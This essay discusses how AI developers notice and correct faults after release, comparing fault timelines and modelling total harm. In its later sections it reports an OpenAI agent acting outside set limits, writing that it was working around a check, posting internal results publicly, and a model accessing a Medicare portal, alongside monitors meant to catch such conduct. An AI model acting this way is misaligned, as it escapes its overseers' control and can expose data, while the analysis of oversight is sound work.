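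Iteration can partly work, though Wentworth distinguishes only between worlds where it works and worlds where it fails. For example, training on ratings might fix nine faults and hide a tenth. Whether the developer is then better off depends on how dangerous the tenth is and whether anyone learned how to look for it by finding the first nine.

Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tries to put a number on this. Harms imagines an extremely careful team that starts with a fairly powerful AI, mostly under control, and works step by step towards one that reliably accepts correction. Harms gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception or hidden problems do, and a 70% chance that the team's confusion about its own goal does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is:

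0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11

Harms presents this as thinking aloud and agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it will. An 11% chance of success would be workable for most products, because a team that made twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. It is a terrible chance if one failure rules out any further attempts.

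In the comments, Wentworth points out that training can reward a model for appearing to search itself for faults, but cannot directly reward it for really doing so. He adds that trial and error does work in some cases, because market feedback can improve a product if a fair share of customers can recognise its problems. Lawyers, for example, can recognise an invented court case once they look it up. Flattery is harder to correct this way, because people in experiments rated flattering replies more highly than candid ones.

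Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even a long run of successful corrections is weak evidence that correction will work on stronger systems. A safety method may work on every model up to some level of ability and then stop working, quite possibly at the point where failures become more dangerous. If that happens, developers who wait for visible damage before responding will respond too late.

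Chance alone also makes a clean record less reassuring than it looks. If every release carried a 14% risk of disaster, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of making twenty releases without one. Twenty safe releases therefore do not quite rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly accept, even if the next model is exactly like the previous ones.

OpenAI responds to uncertainty by stacking several safeguards, so that a serious fault would have to get past all of them. If four safeguards each miss one fault in ten, independently of one another, only one fault in 10,000 gets through, but if they all miss the same faults, one in ten does. Mowshowitz expects safeguards to become more likely to fail together as models improve, because the skills that defeat one would mostly defeat the others.

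Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He distinguishes closed releases, which a developer can withdraw, from open ones, which it cannot. He thinks OpenAI was right to find out whether GPT-2 was harmful while it could still turn the model off, though people now laugh at that caution because the model turned out to be harmless.

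### Adding up the harm

A simple model shows what each of these disagreements is about:

total harm = people affected per day × daily harm to each × (days to notice + days to diagnose + days to fix) + harm that correction cannot undo

The last term covers whatever continues after the fix, such as the accounts people on X kept following after they turned the ranking off.

Engineers analyse ordinary software failures in much the same way. In Google's guide *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) asks them to estimate how long a failure takes to detect, how long it takes to repair, what share of users it affects and how often it happens. If engineers roll back a change before diagnosing the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the days spent on diagnosis don't prolong the failure.

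The following example uses invented numbers, with harm measured in arbitrary points. Neither fault does any lasting damage.

| | Severe fault | Mild fault |
|---|---|---|
| People affected per day | 10 million | 10 million |
| Daily harm to each | 5 points | 1 point |
| Days to notice | 2 | 90 |
| Days to diagnose | 1 | 20 |
| Days to fix | 2 | 10 |
| Total harm | 250 million points | 1,200 million points |

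The mild fault does almost five times as much harm because it lasts 24 times as long. Fixing it in one day instead of ten would reduce the total harm by only 7.5%, while noticing it after 30 days instead of 90 would halve the total.

The sum treats one point of harm to each of five people as equal to five points of harm to one person. That is reasonable for annoyance but much less so when one of the harms is death, so the model is not enough to decide how to weigh GPT-4o's everyday flattery against the crises it may have contributed to in a few people.

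In a second invented example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) publishes the medical files of 100,000 people. The developer takes the files down after one day, but strangers have already copied them.

Harm before the fix: 100,000 people × 10 points × 1 day = 1 million points

Harm after the fix: 100,000 people × 500 points = 50 million points

A developer who took the files down instantly would prevent at most 1 million of the 51 million points of harm, or 2%, and only if nobody had already copied them. A test that caught half of such faults before release would prevent far more, 25.5 million points on average.

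Foresight also reduces the number of faults, but the model doesn't account for this because it describes one fault at a time. Suppose one developer releases twelve faults a year and corrects each in five days, while another releases two and corrects each in 30 days. If the faults are equally bad and do no lasting damage, both developers' users suffer equally, for 60 days a year. Fast correction can therefore make up for poor foresight, but only for faults that the developer notices early and that do little lasting damage.

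### Does speed follow the product or the fault?

The dates of four real faults show where the time went.

| Fault | Onset | Notice | Diagnosis | Fix | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery after the GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | From 28 April, still tentative on 2 May | 28–29 April | 5 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Early 2026, after GPT-5.4 | Mid-March 2026, though GPT-5.5 kept the habit | At least 4 months |
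| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August | By 4 September | 4–16 September | 30 to 42 days |
| Facebook's failure to demote misinformation | 2019, with no noticeable effect until October 2021 | October 2021 | By 11 March 2022 | 11 March 2022 | 5 months from the first effects |

Anthropic was slow to notice its fault, Facebook to find the cause, and OpenAI to decide that the goblins were worth investigating.

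The three chatbot faults lasted from five days to at least four months, so the type of product doesn't reliably predict how quickly companies correct a fault. Feeds vary too, since Meta stopped the surge in violent Reels within days. The flattery and the violent Reels, the two faults corrected in days, began suddenly and were obvious to people looking at a single screen. The three slower faults showed up mainly in totals or looked like normal variation.

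Four rows are too few to prove a pattern, and repair times are unreliable evidence even in large numbers. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report based partly on simulations, Štěpán Davidovič concludes that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends. The cases are also not a random sample, since OpenAI and Anthropic wrote up their own faults, while the public learned of Facebook's from a leak. The faults also varied in urgency, and a company has little reason to rush to fix one as minor as the goblins.

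Three later faults in one product avoid some of these difficulties. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
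| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The company, the product and many of the users were the same, yet the slowest correction took more than eight times as long as the fastest. The 34 days had little to do with detection, since Anthropic had reduced the thinking on purpose and told users so. It reversed the change after a month of complaints. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm its cause. The instruction was a short passage of text, and staff took it out after they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and saw a 3% drop on one test.

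That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before release. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like one vague decline.

The product does matter in that chatbot users can send a conversation showing both what they asked and what came back, whereas Facebook's users had nothing comparable to send. As it did in 2025, Anthropic credits the users who sent in reports or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

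### The agent that OpenAI paused in 2026

Most of these faults affected what a chatbot wrote to someone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a harder test of iterative deployment, involving a model it built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored what it did. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. The company paused access because its existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

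Staff then turned the failures into new tests. They found that their models retained instructions less well over long tasks, and trained the new one to retain them better. They also added a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far in a task, and can pause the work and alert the user. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and by 20 July several weeks had passed without a serious breach.

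OpenAI kept nearly every part of the model's sum small by giving few people access, having staff watch, and keeping the ability to pause the agent at any time. It had not foreseen these particular failures, but it expected some and limited access accordingly. Expecting some failures is much easier than forecasting side effects, as researchers are trying to do, because nobody has to identify the fault in advance. OpenAI's approach also fits Mowshowitz's view that developers can take more risks in a closed release, since they have better options if something goes wrong.

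The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. There were few replays, and the model did not always attempt the same thing twice. The new tests came from failures that somebody had noticed, which makes Wentworth's dashboard relevant. Training a model until it passes such tests may remove the behaviour, or only the versions that the tests can detect. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This counts against the second possibility, though the company could judge real use only by what its staff and monitors saw.

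One failure also had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. During a test, the model worked out a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but it posted them on the public page of a contest for such methods. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was testing the model. The leak did no obvious harm because it only revealed a useful technique. If the model had posted a password or somebody's medical file, people could also have read it before OpenAI closed the post.

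### Can people read thousands of actions?

A person can read an ordinary chatbot reply in about a minute, but a long-running agent might search files, run programs and send messages for days. If it takes 5,000 actions, reading them all at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours.

Reading the actions one by one may also miss the fault. OpenAI found that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For example, an agent might copy a private file into a folder and later make that folder public. The agent's record of 5,000 actions contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, so in this respect it resembles a feed.

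An agent is still easier to investigate than a feed. One record can contain all the evidence of what the agent did, so a patient reader could find the fault without comparing thousands of people or estimating what would have happened otherwise. The record may also include the agent's own explanation. In one case OpenAI describes, the model wrote, both to the user and in its private reasoning, that it was working around a check. A reader who searched for such remarks would have found the problem quickly, but this method works only if models keep writing them.

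In practice, other models, such as OpenAI's new monitor, do much of the reading. They miss some problems and flag some harmless work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often.

A record is also useful only if someone examines it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

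According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity because of a different incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI had published its account of the paused agent in July, before it knew about the portal.

No member of the public could have posted a transcript of this fault, and the agency that ran the portal had no conversation to read because it had not been talking to the model. The access ended long before anyone noticed it, so the harm did not grow with each day of delay, as it would with a flattering chatbot. But for those 84 days the agency did not know that its portal had a weakness someone else could have found and used.
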